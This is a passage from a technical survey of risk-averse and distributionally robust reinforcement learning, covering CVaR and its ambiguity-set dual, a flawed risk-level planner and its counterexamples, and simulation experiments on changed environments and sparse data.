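Löhr and colleagues showed the difference in a simulated driving task with a short route through hazards. An agent that applied CVaR to its estimated probabilities drove into the hazards as long as its data contained no crash there, while an agent with a likelihood-based set took a detour.

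The worst-case mean over a total variation or Wasserstein set is a coherent risk measure, so the general theorems cover it. But unlike CVaR and entropic risk, it also depends on the values of outcomes that have zero probability under the nominal model. The designer has to list those outcomes, so none of these sets protects against kinds of failure the designer hasn't thought of.

Another remedy is to keep CVaR and change the nominal model. If the designer adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the twenty trials, the estimated failure probability becomes 1/22, CVaR at alpha = 0.1 is about −3.6, and the agent refuses the fast method. The protection comes from the designer's assumption that failures are possible, and the risk measure only amplifies the effect of that assumption.

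### A set fixed by taste and a set fixed by evidence

The choice of alpha is a preference about how much weight bad outcomes should get, and the dual turns it into an ambiguity set of fixed relative size. At alpha = 0.5, the set allows the failure probability to double whether the estimate rests on twenty trials or ten thousand. A set built from data shrinks as trials accumulate. The table shows the likelihood-based set with c = 0.05 when 5 percent of trials fail, and the alpha at which CVaR would give the same score.

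| Trials | Failures | Highest failure probability in the set | Worst mean | Matching alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.255 | 2.3 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.12 | 6.4 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.069 | 7.9 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.056 | 8.3 | 0.90 |

An agent using CVaR at alpha = 0.41 and one using the likelihood-based set therefore agree after 100 trials, but after 10,000 only the second chooses the fast method. Osogami's equivalence holds for one nominal model at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that two agents will keep agreeing as they learn.

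The CVaR agent can also be more cautious than the data-based agent in a state with plenty of data and, at the same moment, less cautious in a state with little. Suppose the fast method has failed in 5 percent of trials at two sites, with 10,000 trials at one and twenty at the other. An agent using CVaR at alpha = 0.5 values the method at 7 at both sites, while the data-based agent values it at 8.3 at the well-tested site and 2.3 at the other. If the alternative at the well-tested site is worth 8, the CVaR agent takes the alternative and the data-based agent takes the fast method. If the alternative at the other site is worth 5, the CVaR agent takes the fast method and the data-based agent takes the alternative.

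This matters most when the estimate is wrong. One failure in twenty trials is compatible with a true failure probability of 0.15, but CVaR at alpha = 0.5 guards only against values up to 0.10. Löhr and colleagues note more generally that if the true distribution lies outside the set around the estimate, the worst case within that set offers no protection. Their rule therefore has two parameters, alpha for the outcomes and c for the models. At c = 1, only the best estimate remains and the rule is ordinary CVaR. At alpha = 1, it is the worst-case mean.

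Their method also adjusts the set to each new input. A neural network turns inputs into vectors, and each training example counts as more evidence the closer its vector is to the new input's. The total evidence replaces n in the formula. With total evidence of 20 and no failures, the failure probability can be at most 0.14. For an input unlike anything in the data, the total might be 0.5, which allows a failure probability of up to 0.9975. The network is the weak point, because an unfamiliar input gets a narrow set if the network places it close to familiar ones. Löhr and colleagues say that the method's sensitivity to the quality of these vectors needs closer study.

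Ni and Lai's NCVaR, whose limits vary by state and action, can reproduce some of these differences in size. But someone has to update the limits as data arrives. Because the limits bound density ratios, they also can't add an outcome that the nominal model excludes.

### Planning with the risk level as a state

For static CVaR, the equivalence with a budget for the whole run holds for every policy, including the best one, but it doesn't provide a way to find the best policy. Chow and colleagues proposed dynamic programming with nature's remaining budget, expressed as a CVaR level y, as part of the state. In terms of rewards, V(s,y) is supposed to be the highest CVaR at level y that the agent can get from state s. Their equation is

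V(s,y) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ min over ξ of Σ p(s′|s,a) ξ(s′) V(s′, y × ξ(s′)) ],

where each factor ξ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/y and the altered probabilities add up to 1.

Since y can take any value between 0 and 1, the planner computes V on a grid of levels and interpolates between them. It interpolates y × V(s,y) because y times the CVaR at level y is piecewise linear in y when returns take finitely many values. For the fast method, this product is −20y up to y = 0.05 and 10y − 1.5 above that. On a map with 3,312 states and 21 levels, the computation took about two hours.

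The planner's updates converge, but not always to the optimal CVaR, however fine the grid. Chow and colleagues had published a proof that the error disappears as the grid becomes finer, and the planner's main attraction was that a single run would give the best policy for every starting state and every alpha.

### The exchange of maximum and minimum

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, traced the error to a single step. The CVaR of a fixed policy is a minimum over nature's choices, so finding the best policy means solving

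max over policies of [ min over nature's choices of the mean return ].

The planner instead solves

min over nature's choices of [ max over actions of the mean return ].

In the first problem, the agent commits to a policy before nature divides its budget among the states. In the second, nature divides the budget first, and the agent chooses its action knowing the resulting level. Moving second cannot hurt the agent, so the second problem's value is at least as high as the first's and can be higher. Chow and colleagues treat the two values as equal in one line of their optimality proof, without giving a reason.

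The robust Bellman equation for rectangular sets does not have this problem, because the best action in a state does not depend on how likely nature has made that state. In Chow and colleagues' equation, the best action can depend on y, which nature controls.

Hau and colleagues' counterexample has one decision and sets alpha to 0.5. A run starts in state A or B with equal probability. State B gives a reward of 10. In state A, the agent can take a safe action that yields 0 or a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6.

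With the safe action, half of the runs yield 0 and half yield 10, so the worst half averages 0. With the gamble, 20 percent of runs yield −50, 50 percent yield 10 and 30 percent yield 100, so the worst half averages (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The safe action therefore gives the best possible CVaR, which is 0.

The planner reports 4. Nature can double any probability, so it can set the probability of starting in A anywhere from 0 to 1. In this example, that probability is also the level y in state A. The table gives the total value for three of nature's choices and the lowest value over all of them.

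| Altered probability of A | Gamble | Safe action | Value used by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest over all choices | −14 | 0 | 4 |

If the agent has committed to the safe action, nature makes A certain and the value is 0. But the planner's equation lets the agent switch to the gamble when A is certain, for a mean of 40, so nature's best choice in that equation is 0.6, which gives 4. No policy achieves a value of 4, because an agent in state A has to take one action or the other.

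At level 0.6 the two actions are tied, so the planner might still pick the right one. In another example from Hau and colleagues it can't. State B now pays 200, and state A offers three actions:

- The safe action pays 0.
- The moderate gamble pays −100 or 400 with equal probability.
- The large gamble pays −600 with probability 0.25 and 600 with probability 0.75.

At alpha = 0.5, the moderate gamble has the best CVaR, 50. The planner reports 100 and picks the safe action or the large gamble, both of which have a true CVaR of 0. It never picks the moderate gamble because, at every level in state A, one of the other actions looks better. Hau and colleagues show that larger payoffs for the large gamble can make the loss arbitrarily large, and that the fault can arise at any alpha strictly between 0 and 1.

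In the accident example, the planner finds the best plan and computes its CVaR correctly as −15.6. But when the planner is wrong, it overestimates the value, which is more dangerous than underestimating it for an agent that is supposed to be cautious.

### Why evaluating a fixed policy still works

Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler proved that the level-based calculation is correct for a policy whose actions don't depend on the level. Hau and colleagues later gave a short proof of their own. It starts from the dual, in which nature minimises the mean by choosing a weight for every complete outcome. Nature can choose these weights in two stages without changing the minimum, first setting the total weight of each starting state and then dividing it among the outcomes that follow. For each state, the second minimisation gives that state's CVaR at an adjusted level.

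For the gamble in the two-action example, nature gives state A a weight of 0.4. The level in state A is also 0.4, so only the loss of −50 counts there, and the total is 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 10 = −14, as before. The agent makes no choice during this calculation, so there is no maximum to exchange with the minimum.

EVaR doesn't have this property in the form that Ni and Lai proposed in 2022. Hau and colleagues give a counterexample in which the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability and alpha = 0.75. The proposed formula gives one third, which is the CVaR, while the true EVaR is about 0.14. They also derive a correct formula for evaluating a policy, in which the divergences at successive steps share one total limit. This formula fails when used to choose a policy, for the same reason that the CVaR formula does.

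Value at risk, the alpha-quantile of the return, can be optimised with levels. This works because its formula is a maximum over the ways of dividing the level among states, and two maxima can be taken in either order. However, value at risk does not measure how bad the worst outcomes are. At alpha = 0.1, it gives the fast method a score of 10.

### Algorithms that inherit the error

Several researchers had built on the level-based planner by the time the counterexample appeared. Hau and colleagues list a faster version by Stanko and Macek, a safety analysis by Chapman and colleagues, two papers by Ding and Feinberg, an application to motion planning for automated vehicles by Jin and colleagues, and the Bayesian planner of Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes's result that CVaR covers both chance and ignorance still stands, because it doesn't depend on the planner. Ni and Lai's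 later planner for NCVaR must have the same fault, since NCVaR includes ordinary CVaR as a special case.

Bäuerle and Ott's method, which adds the accumulated reward to the state, is unaffected because it maximises over both the threshold and the policy. In the two-action example, a threshold of 10 gives −14 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action, and no other threshold gives more than 0.

### The evaluation gap

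The counterexamples prove that the planner can fail, but they don't show when it will. Godbout and Durand studied this question using the CVaR evaluation gap, the value that the level-based equation gives a policy minus the policy's true CVaR. They proved that the gap is never negative. This is because any changes nature makes step by step multiply into an allowed change to whole runs, but some allowed changes to whole runs can't be broken down into steps that the equation considers.

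Their test is whether one can assign a level to every point of every run so that three conditions hold:

- The level starts at alpha and ends at alpha times the factor by which the true worst case multiplies the probability of that run.
- At each point, the average of the possible next levels, under the nominal probabilities, equals the current level.
- The action that the policy prescribes at the assigned level is the action that the agent takes there.

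For deterministic policies and runs of fixed length, they proved that the gap is zero exactly when some true worst case allows such an assignment. If a policy ignores the level, the last condition always holds, which gives another proof that the calculation works for such policies.

In the three-action example, the planner's policy takes the safe action in state A at levels up to 0.5 and the large gamble at higher levels. The equation leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, so the level in A stays at 0.5 and the agent takes the safe action. The value is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 200 = 100.

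In the true worst case for this behaviour, every run starts in A and yields 0. The first two conditions require a level of 1 in state A. But at level 1 the policy prescribes the large gamble, while the agent takes the safe action, so no assignment satisfies all three conditions. The gap is 100.

Other policies that depend on the level have no gap. In an example from Godbout and Durand, one such policy takes the moderate gamble at levels of 0.5 and above and the safe action below. The equation gives it a value of 50, which is its true CVaR and the best possible. The planner could have chosen this policy, but it chose one with an inflated score of 100.

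### No single policy for every risk level

Godbout and Durand also proved that, in general, no algorithm can fulfil the original hope of one policy for every alpha. Their proof uses the same three-action example. The table gives the true CVaR of each action at three starting values of alpha.

| Starting alpha | Safe action | Moderate gamble | Large gamble | Level in state A under the best action |
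|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −100 | −200 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 67 | 100 | 133 | 0.5 |

The best action differs in each row, but the level in state A is always 0.5. A policy that depends only on the state and the level acts the same way in all three cases, so it can't be optimal in all of them.

The threshold in Bäuerle and Ott's method does distinguish them. The best thresholds are 0, 200 and 600. With a threshold of 200, for example, the expected shortfall in state A is 150 for the moderate gamble and 200 for each other action, so the agent chooses the moderate gamble.

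Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. This gives up the main advantage of the level-based method, but they still consider this approach practical because the levels are bounded. They leave open whether every policy has a level-based version without a gap, and they have no way to detect a gap without first working out the policy's true worst case.

A developer can still check a particular result by simulating the returned policy and estimating its CVaR. The planner's reported value is never below the best possible CVaR, apart from errors due to the grid. If the simulated CVaR matches the reported value, the policy is optimal for that alpha. If it is lower, no other policy can improve on it by more than the difference. In the three-action example, the difference is 100, and switching to the moderate gamble would gain 50.

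## Simulation experiments with altered environments

The equivalence theorems guarantee a return only for models inside the matching ambiguity set. Researchers test whether cautious policies also work under other changes by training an agent in one simulator and scoring it in an altered copy. The copy usually has the same kinds of states, but actions have different effects.

### A map with displaced obstacles

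Chow and colleagues ran what seems to be the first direct test of whether a CVaR policy withstands errors in its model. Their agent crosses a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move has a cost of 1, and hitting an obstacle has a cost of 40 and ends the run. With probability 0.05, a move takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead. They computed a risk-neutral policy and a CVaR policy at alpha = 0.11 on the original map. They then made twenty altered maps, moving each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5, and ran both policies twenty times on each.

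The risk-neutral policy failed in over 120 of its 400 runs and the CVaR policy in 5. On successful runs, the mean return was −18.14 for the risk-neutral policy and −18.88 for the CVaR policy. Later moves count for less under the discount factor of 0.95, so this 4 percent difference corresponds to a detour of about ten extra moves on a route of nearly fifty.

Chow and colleagues computed the CVaR policy with a planner whose claimed optimality Hau and colleagues later refuted, so the policy may not have the best possible CVaR. The failure counts are still a valid comparison of the two policies, however those policies were found.

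The set-up gave the risk-neutral policy little incentive to avoid collisions. Because the penalty is also discounted, a collision after thirty moves brings the total cost to only about 24, compared with 18 for a successful run. A larger penalty would probably have narrowed the gap between the two policies.

The CVaR dual doesn't explain the result either. When an obstacle moves into a free cell, entering that cell ends the run, an outcome that has zero probability under the original map, so no limit on density ratios covers the change. A more likely explanation is that the CVaR policy kept its distance from obstacles to avoid slipping into them, and this margin also protected it from obstacles that had moved by one cell.

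### Adversaries and ensembles

Later experiments mostly use deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy and the value estimates. The standard test bed is MuJoCo, a physics simulator with simple robots such as the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker and the running HalfCheetah. Experimenters train a robot with one set of physical parameters, then test it with a different mass or ground friction.

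In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto and colleagues introduced RARL, a training method that treats modelling errors as extra forces on the robot. A second agent, the adversary, learns to apply forces that make the first fail, while the first learns to succeed despite them. They found that the resulting policies also coped better with changes between training and test conditions.

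A year earlier, Rajeswaran and colleagues proposed EPOpt, which trains one policy on many simulators with different physical parameters and updates it only on the runs with the lowest returns. This amounts to optimising CVaR over both the choice of simulator and the randomness within each simulator.

Adversarial training can be unstable. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), RARL's adversary may learn faster than the agent and apply forces too strong to learn from. The paper regulates the adversary through its objective. Agents trained this way against forces also coped better when an object's mass differed from its value in training, most clearly when balancing a double pendulum. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) argues that methods like RARL assume someone has already chosen a suitable range of disturbances. If the range includes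 unrealistically hard ones, the agent prepares for conditions it will never meet.

### Generating bad runs

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) replaced the adversary with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps. The model generates ten-step segments of a run. A second network predicts the return, and at each denoising step the method shifts the states slightly to lower this prediction. The agent trains on the resulting bad runs, collects new experience in the real simulator, and uses it to improve both networks.

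The method limits how far it shifts the runs by splitting the CVaR dual's limit of 1/alpha evenly across the N denoising steps, giving each step a factor of (1/alpha)^(1/N). However, the formula enforces this limit only at the centre of each step's shifted distribution. Shifting a bell curve raises the probability of outcomes far out on one side by an unlimited factor, so some generated runs exceed the limit. The formula does keep the total KL divergence to at most log(1/alpha), which is the limit for EVaR. The method also tilts runs by an exponential of their return, as the worst case for EVaR does, so it is closer to optimising EVaR than CVaR.

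Foffano and colleagues trained the agent for 1.5 million steps on five MuJoCo tasks with the default physics. They then varied masses, friction, gravity and motor strength. The six comparison methods included:

- PPO and TRPO, two standard methods with no special protection;
- DR-PPO, which trains PPO on randomly varied physics;
- M2TD3, which trains against the worst physics in a given range;
- CPPO, which adds a CVaR constraint to PPO;
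- PolyGRAD, the diffusion method on which theirs builds.

In most of the altered simulators, the new method matched or beat all six methods it was compared with. Foffano and colleagues present these results as curves and give exact scores only for the unaltered simulators. PPO and TRPO still performed surprisingly well, which they attribute to well-tuned implementations.

Like most of the other methods, the new method got worse at balancing a pendulum when the cart was much heavier. Foffano and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model generates only runs that are plausible under the original physics, so it rarely prepares the agent for extreme changes. When they gave twice as much experience to the methods that don't learn a model of the environment, one of these, M2TD3, overtook the new method on the altered Walker. The new method also took nearly four days to train on a cluster, while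 M2TD3 took two to four hours on a laptop.

### Widening the set during training

Satheesh and colleagues tested their method, which gradually enlarges a KL ambiguity set, on HalfCheetah, Walker, Hopper and Humanoid. They added it to three standard learning algorithms and compared the results with those from the plain algorithms, a fixed-size set and four other ways of varying the set's size. The largest set allowed a KL divergence of 1 at every step. In the two-outcome fast method, this would let the failure probability rise from 0.05 to about 0.56.

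After a million training steps, they randomly rescaled each physical parameter by up to a set limit, which ranged from 10 to 50 percent. The table gives mean returns with PPO for the lowest and highest limits.

| Robot | Change of up to | Plain PPO | Fixed set | Widening set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 1,468 | 1,517 | 2,339 |
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 386 | 478 | 935 |
| Walker | 10% | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 |
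| Walker | 50% | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| Hopper | 10% | 1,083 | 529 | 1,280 |
| Hopper | 50% | 416 | 267 | 474 |
| Humanoid | 10% | 133 | 132 | 216 |
| Humanoid | 50% | 127 | 128 | 215 |

The widening set has the highest score in every row. Satheesh and colleagues also tested random actions and noisy observations, and report that their method beat the next best by an average of 24.1 percent across all the tests. But with DDPG, another of the three algorithms, choosing the set's size at random gave better results on Hopper than widening it did, at every level of physical change.

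These scores don't clearly show greater robustness, though. The widening-set agent is already ahead when the physics has barely changed. Between the smallest and the largest change, it loses slightly more of its return than plain PPO on Walker (68 percent compared with 62) and Hopper (63 percent compared with 62). Its decline is clearly smaller only on HalfCheetah (60 percent compared with 74). Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from learning a better policy in general.

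Satheesh and colleagues describe MuJoCo's unaltered dynamics as deterministic, so each state and action leads to exactly one next state. A KL uncertainty set can't include outcomes that the nominal model rules out, so here it contains only the nominal model. With exact calculations, the plain and robust agents would therefore have the same objective.

The results must therefore come from the approximations. With only one possible next state, the correct τ in the KL formula is zero. If the network that predicts τ outputs a positive value, the estimated values fall in proportion to the size of the set, which may be why the large fixed set did so badly on Walker and Hopper. Satheesh and colleagues suggest instead that the gains come from better exploration, because the worst-case calculation adds variety to the transitions.

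### Risk-sensitive and robust agents under the same changes

Few experiments test a risk-sensitive and a robust method on the same environment changes. Satheesh and colleagues included no risk-sensitive method. Foffano and colleagues included both M2TD3 and CPPO, but comparing the two would give little evidence about their objectives, because only M2TD3 is given the range of physics settings in advance and the methods build on different learning algorithms. Neither is consistently ahead even in the unaltered simulators, where M2TD3 scores higher on HalfCheetah and Walker and CPPO scores higher on the other three tasks.

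Han and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by simulating a shop that holds up to 10 units of stock and faces random demand. Placing an order costs 3, each leftover unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 2. The table gives the best policies for the training environment. It uses iterated CVaR, and the two robust policies come from earlier papers.

| Objective | When to reorder | Stock after reordering |
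|---|---|---|
| Mean | At 2 units or fewer | 8 |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.5 | At 4 or fewer | 8 |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.2 | At 5 or fewer | 8 |
| Robust, KL set | At 4 or fewer | 7 |
| Robust, Wasserstein set | At 3 or fewer | 7 or 8, depending on current stock |

Risk aversion affects only the timing of the shop's reorders, while the robust objectives also affect their size. Han and colleagues take this to illustrate the difference between risk sensitivity and robustness. But iterated CVaR is itself a robust objective, so the table compares ambiguity sets of different shapes.

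Han and colleagues also tested learning agents under changed conditions. In a second task, the agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads and can bet on whether the next toss will give more heads or fewer. Each coin lands heads with probability 0.6 in training and between 0.3 and 0.9 in the tests. They scored each agent by its worst result across the test conditions. The policy that was best in training still outperformed the robust ones when the changes were small, and all the agents did about equally badly when the changes were large. The robust agents were ahead only when the size of the change matched the size of their ambiguity set.

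Han and colleagues scored the KL and Wasserstein agents by their mean cost and the iterated CVaR agent by its CVaR, so their results don't show how CVaR compares with a robust objective. Their own method, which averages over the worst candidate models, had lower worst-case costs than the same method with a plain average over models.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation* (2022) approximates a robust objective with a risk-averse one, which subtracts a multiple of the return's standard deviation from its mean. For a small KL limit ε, the multiple is about √(2ε). In the three-outcome version of the fast method with ε = 0.02, this gives 6.9, close to the exact worst mean of 6.7. The paper reports that agents trained this way were robust to changed dynamics in MuJoCo.

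### What caution costs when nothing changes

In the unaltered environment, a cautious policy can at best match the mean return of the best risk-neutral policy. Han and colleagues' KL and Wasserstein agents fell short of it, never reaching the best policy for the training environment. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) gives an idea of when caution helps. In a small three-step problem, all the robust policies beat the ordinary one only once the change exceeded 0.6 on the experiment's scale.

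Caution may also make agents slower. *DiffCVaR* (2026) tested robots that navigate among obstacles using a CVaR-based safety rule and adapt how cautious they are. With more obstacles than in training, they reached the goal in 88.2 percent of runs, compared with 42.4 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning, but took nearly three times as long. Using CVaR was not enough by itself, since another CVaR-based controller succeeded in only 40.4 percent of runs.

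In deep reinforcement learning, the loss of return from robust training is often hard to detect when the environment is unaltered. The table gives the mean returns that Foffano and colleagues measured with unaltered physics.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New diffusion method | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 | −4.0 | 1,000 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 | −4.5 | 1,000 |
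| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 | −5.2 | 1,000 |
| CPPO | 2,596 | 2,173 | 2,164 | −6.1 | 980 |
| DR-PPO | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 | −15.8 | 1,000 |
| M2TD3 | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 | −21.3 | 635 |

The fairest comparisons are between methods that share a base algorithm. CPPO scores below PPO on four of the five tasks, but most of the gaps are within the statistical error. DR-PPO's caution clearly lowers its score on Reacher, a robot arm task. The new method scores at least as high as PolyGRAD on every task except Hopper, where it scores slightly lower.

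Risk-averse training sometimes raises returns. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024) found that agents with exponential utility beat risk-neutral ones both on the training distribution and after it changed. But when agents were too risk-averse, learning became unstable and performance collapsed. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) combined the mean with CVaR and improved performance on HalfCheetah and Walker, with little difference on Hopper.

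If a cautious agent has a higher mean return in the unaltered environment, the risk-neutral agent can't have found the policy that maximizes mean return. One explanation in the 2024 paper is that a risk-averse objective reduces variance and so helps the agent learn. Better learning is a benefit, but it makes the tests harder to interpret, because an agent that learned better will probably also score higher after a change, whether or not its objective protects it from that change.

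### The choice of changes

An experimenter who picks the changes to the environment after seeing the results can make almost any method look robust. To avoid this, *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used RARL's changes to mass and friction for its test on Hopper. But if everyone reuses the same few changes, researchers may design methods that handle changes in mass and friction well but few others.

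The tests can also influence training more directly. *DR-SAC* (2025) tried ten sizes of ambiguity set and chose the one with the best overall robustness. Somebody deploying an agent in an unfamiliar environment couldn't make that choice, because it requires knowing what the changes will be. Similarly, DR-PPO trained on Hoppers with varied mass and friction, and Foffano and colleagues varied the same two properties to test it. RARL's test was harder in this respect, because it trained with forces and was tested on different masses.

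Some standard tasks are also poor tests of risk aversion. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) left out several MuJoCo tasks because agents could earn high returns by wandering near their starting point, which made it unclear what a risk-averse policy should do. It instead used a maze and other tasks with a recognisable cautious option, and described designing such tasks as a separate research problem.

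## Simulation experiments in states with little or no data

Suppose an agent has tried the fast method ten times without a failure. Even if the true failure probability is 0.05, this happens about 60 percent of the time. The estimated failure probability is 0, and CVaR can't raise it, so an agent that applies CVaR to this estimate chooses the fast method at any alpha. A robust agent that uses the 95 percent upper limit allows for a failure probability of up to 0.26 and chooses the slow method. It chooses the fast method only after 44 tries without a failure. The table adds a third case, in which both agents know that the failure probability is 0.05.

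| What the agent knows | CVaR at alpha = 0.1, from the best estimate | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tries, no failure | 10, takes the fast method | 2.2, takes the slow method |
| 44 tries, no failure | 10, takes the fast method | 8.0, takes the fast method |
| Failure probability is 0.05 | −5, takes the slow method | 8.5, takes the fast method |

As the agents learn more, they switch in opposite directions. The CVaR agent takes the most risk when it has the least data and becomes cautious only after recording a failure, which is too late if the first failure is the one that must be avoided.

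### The lava test

In 2017, Leike and colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small tasks that includes an early test of agents in unfamiliar conditions. The agent learns to reach a goal on a map with lava, and stepping into the lava ends the run with a penalty. The test then moves the safe passage through the lava up or down by one cell. Leike and colleagues suggested that an agent could succeed either by looking where the lava is and steering around it or by learning a route that stays as far from the lava as possible. Neither of the two standard deep-learning agents they tried solved the task satisfactorily.

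In both the lava test and Chow and colleagues' map with displaced obstacles, the agent has learned what the hazard does, and only the hazard's position changes. Later experiments study a harder case, in which the agent has little or no data on what a hazard does.

### CVaR over a set of plausible models

Löhr and colleagues combine both kinds of caution in one rule. In terms of rewards, their driving agent picks the policy with the highest value of

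max over z of { z − (1/alpha) × max over q in Q of E_q[(z − R)⁺] },

where Q is their likelihood-based set of models, which widens as c falls from 1 towards 0. This is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, except that the expected shortfall comes from the worst model in the set. The score is never higher than the policy's worst-case CVaR.

Several simpler rules are special cases. The table applies them to the fast method after ten clean tries.

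| alpha | Models in the set | What the agent maximises | Score of the fast method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best estimate only (c = 1) | Mean | 10 |
| 0.5 | Best estimate only (c = 1) | CVaR | 10 |
| 1 | Failure probability up to 0.26 (c = 0.05) | Worst-case mean | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | Failure probability up to 0.26 (c = 0.05) | CVaR under the worst model | −5.5 |
| Near 0 | Failure probability up to 0.26 (c = 0.05) | Worst outcome that the set allows | −20 |
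| Any | Every distribution (c near 0) | Worst possible outcome | −20 |

Löhr and colleagues tested the rule on a car that has to reach a target on a small grid. The car loses 1 point per step and gains 40 for reaching the target. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 0.1 probability of a crash. A crash ends the drive and subtracts 8 points. About 27 percent of drives on this route crash, but its mean reward is 20.4, which is higher than the 14 that a safe 26-step detour always gives.

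The car plans from a fixed dataset with 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell and between 1 and 50 of each hazard cell. Löhr and colleagues compared three agents on 150 simulated datasets for each number of hazard-cell observations. An agent that maximised the mean under the estimated probabilities crashed in 27 percent of its drives. One that applied CVaR at alpha = 0.1 to the same estimates drove into the hazard whenever the data contained no crash there. The agent with the combined rule, at alpha = 0.1 and c = 0.15, took the detour every time and never crashed. With this c, a hazard cell without a recorded crash can still have a crash probability of up to 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

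The last two agents differ only in whether they use the set, so comparing them isolates its contribution. The test did not include an agent that maximised the worst-case mean, so it does not isolate the contribution of CVaR. Such an agent would also avoid the hazard at first, but it would take the short route once it had estimated the crash probability accurately enough, because that route has the higher mean.

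The agent chooses the detour only because it has so much data on it. Even after 1,000 observations without a crash, each of the detour's 25 intermediate cells might have a crash probability of 0.0019, which adds up to 0.046 for the whole route. With 100 observations per cell, the total would be about 0.38, and the worst tenth of drives on either route would then all be crashes. Drives that crash on the short route end sooner and take fewer steps, so the agent would choose the short route under this rule.

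On a larger map, a belt of hazard cells twelve rows deep blocks the direct route, and each cell has a crash probability of 0.012. The agent using CVaR on point estimates crossed the belt in every dataset with up to 67 observations per hazard cell. With 90 observations it still crossed in 73 percent of datasets, and it was safe only with 167 or more. At 67 observations, more than half of the hazard cells would have at least one recorded crash, so the agent probably found a path through the remaining cells, which had no recorded crashes only by luck. A planner that searches many routes for the best estimate tends to find routes whose risk is underestimated. The agent with the combined rule took the detour from the first observation on.

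Löhr and colleagues also simulated a hospital that can send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending a patient with sepsis home gives a reward of −20, and admitting a healthy patient gives −8. One group of septic patients has unusual symptoms, and the training data contain only 6 of 120 such cases. A standard classifier had a CVaR of −10.2 at alpha = 0.1. The combined rule raised this to −6.7 and lowered the mean only from −1.63 to −1.97. Applying the same rule to sets built from an ensemble of ten networks also improved outcomes in the tail, but mostly by admitting nearly everyone, so the average penalty was about three times as large.

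The method still had a CVaR of about −6.9 when the training data contained none of the unusual septic cases. Without those cases, a classifier trained to minimise the tail of its losses did no better than the standard one, but including a few was enough to make it avoid the worst mistakes. The simulation's design helps the method because the unusual septic patients lie some distance from the healthy patients they most resemble, so a method that measures distance to the training data can identify them as unfamiliar.

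### Learning which actions are safe

In the driving task, the agent knows which cells it has rarely visited. An agent that sees images needs another way to recognise that a situation is new. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) used disagreement among neural networks for this, and asked whether an agent could work out for itself which actions are cautious.

The first task uses images of handwritten digits. The agent gets 1 point for choosing the action that matches the digit and nothing for a wrong answer. An eleventh action, equivalent to asking for help, always earns 0.25 points. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothes or letters, for which no answer is clearly right. Rewards in the task are not random, so an agent that is averse only to randomness in rewards behaves like an ordinary one. An ordinary agent with a single network asked for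 help on less than 2 percent of the clothing images.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks to predict rewards, each from a different random starting point. They then improved a policy over 100 rounds. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws N of the networks.
2. It computes the policy's mean return under each network's predicted rewards.
3. It averages the k networks with the lowest returns.
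4. It shifts the policy towards actions that do better under this average.

As N grows with k/N fixed, the objective approaches CVaR at level k/N, applied to the uncertainty about rewards. When k = N, it is the mean over the networks.

The networks all learn to predict a reward of 0.25 for asking for help, because training tends to keep their weights small and a constant prediction can be made with weights near zero. For an unfamiliar image, their predictions are similar for this action but differ for the others. Choosing actions based on the networks that predict the lowest rewards therefore favours asking for help, even though nobody has labelled this action as safe.

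The effect depended heavily on how the algorithm chose the worst networks. When it chose them by their average over all the clothing images, the most cautious policy, with k = 1 and N = 20, asked for help on 29 percent of the images. When it computed a policy for one image at a time, that policy asked for help on 89 percent. A network that is pessimistic on average may be optimistic about a particular image, much as one model in a linked ambiguity set can't be the worst in every state. For letters, the most cautious policy asked for help on 6 percent with the first method and 68 percent with the second. The letters it didn't ask for help with, such as o and s, usually looked like digits.

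The second task has no help action. Action a, numbered from 0 to 9, earns a reward of a + 1 if it matches the digit and −(a + 2)/9 if it doesn't. If every digit is equally likely, each action has a mean reward of −0.1, but higher-numbered actions have larger gains and losses. The robust policies chose lower-numbered actions for images of clothes than the ordinary agent did. The difference was smaller for images of letters when the algorithm considered all the images together.

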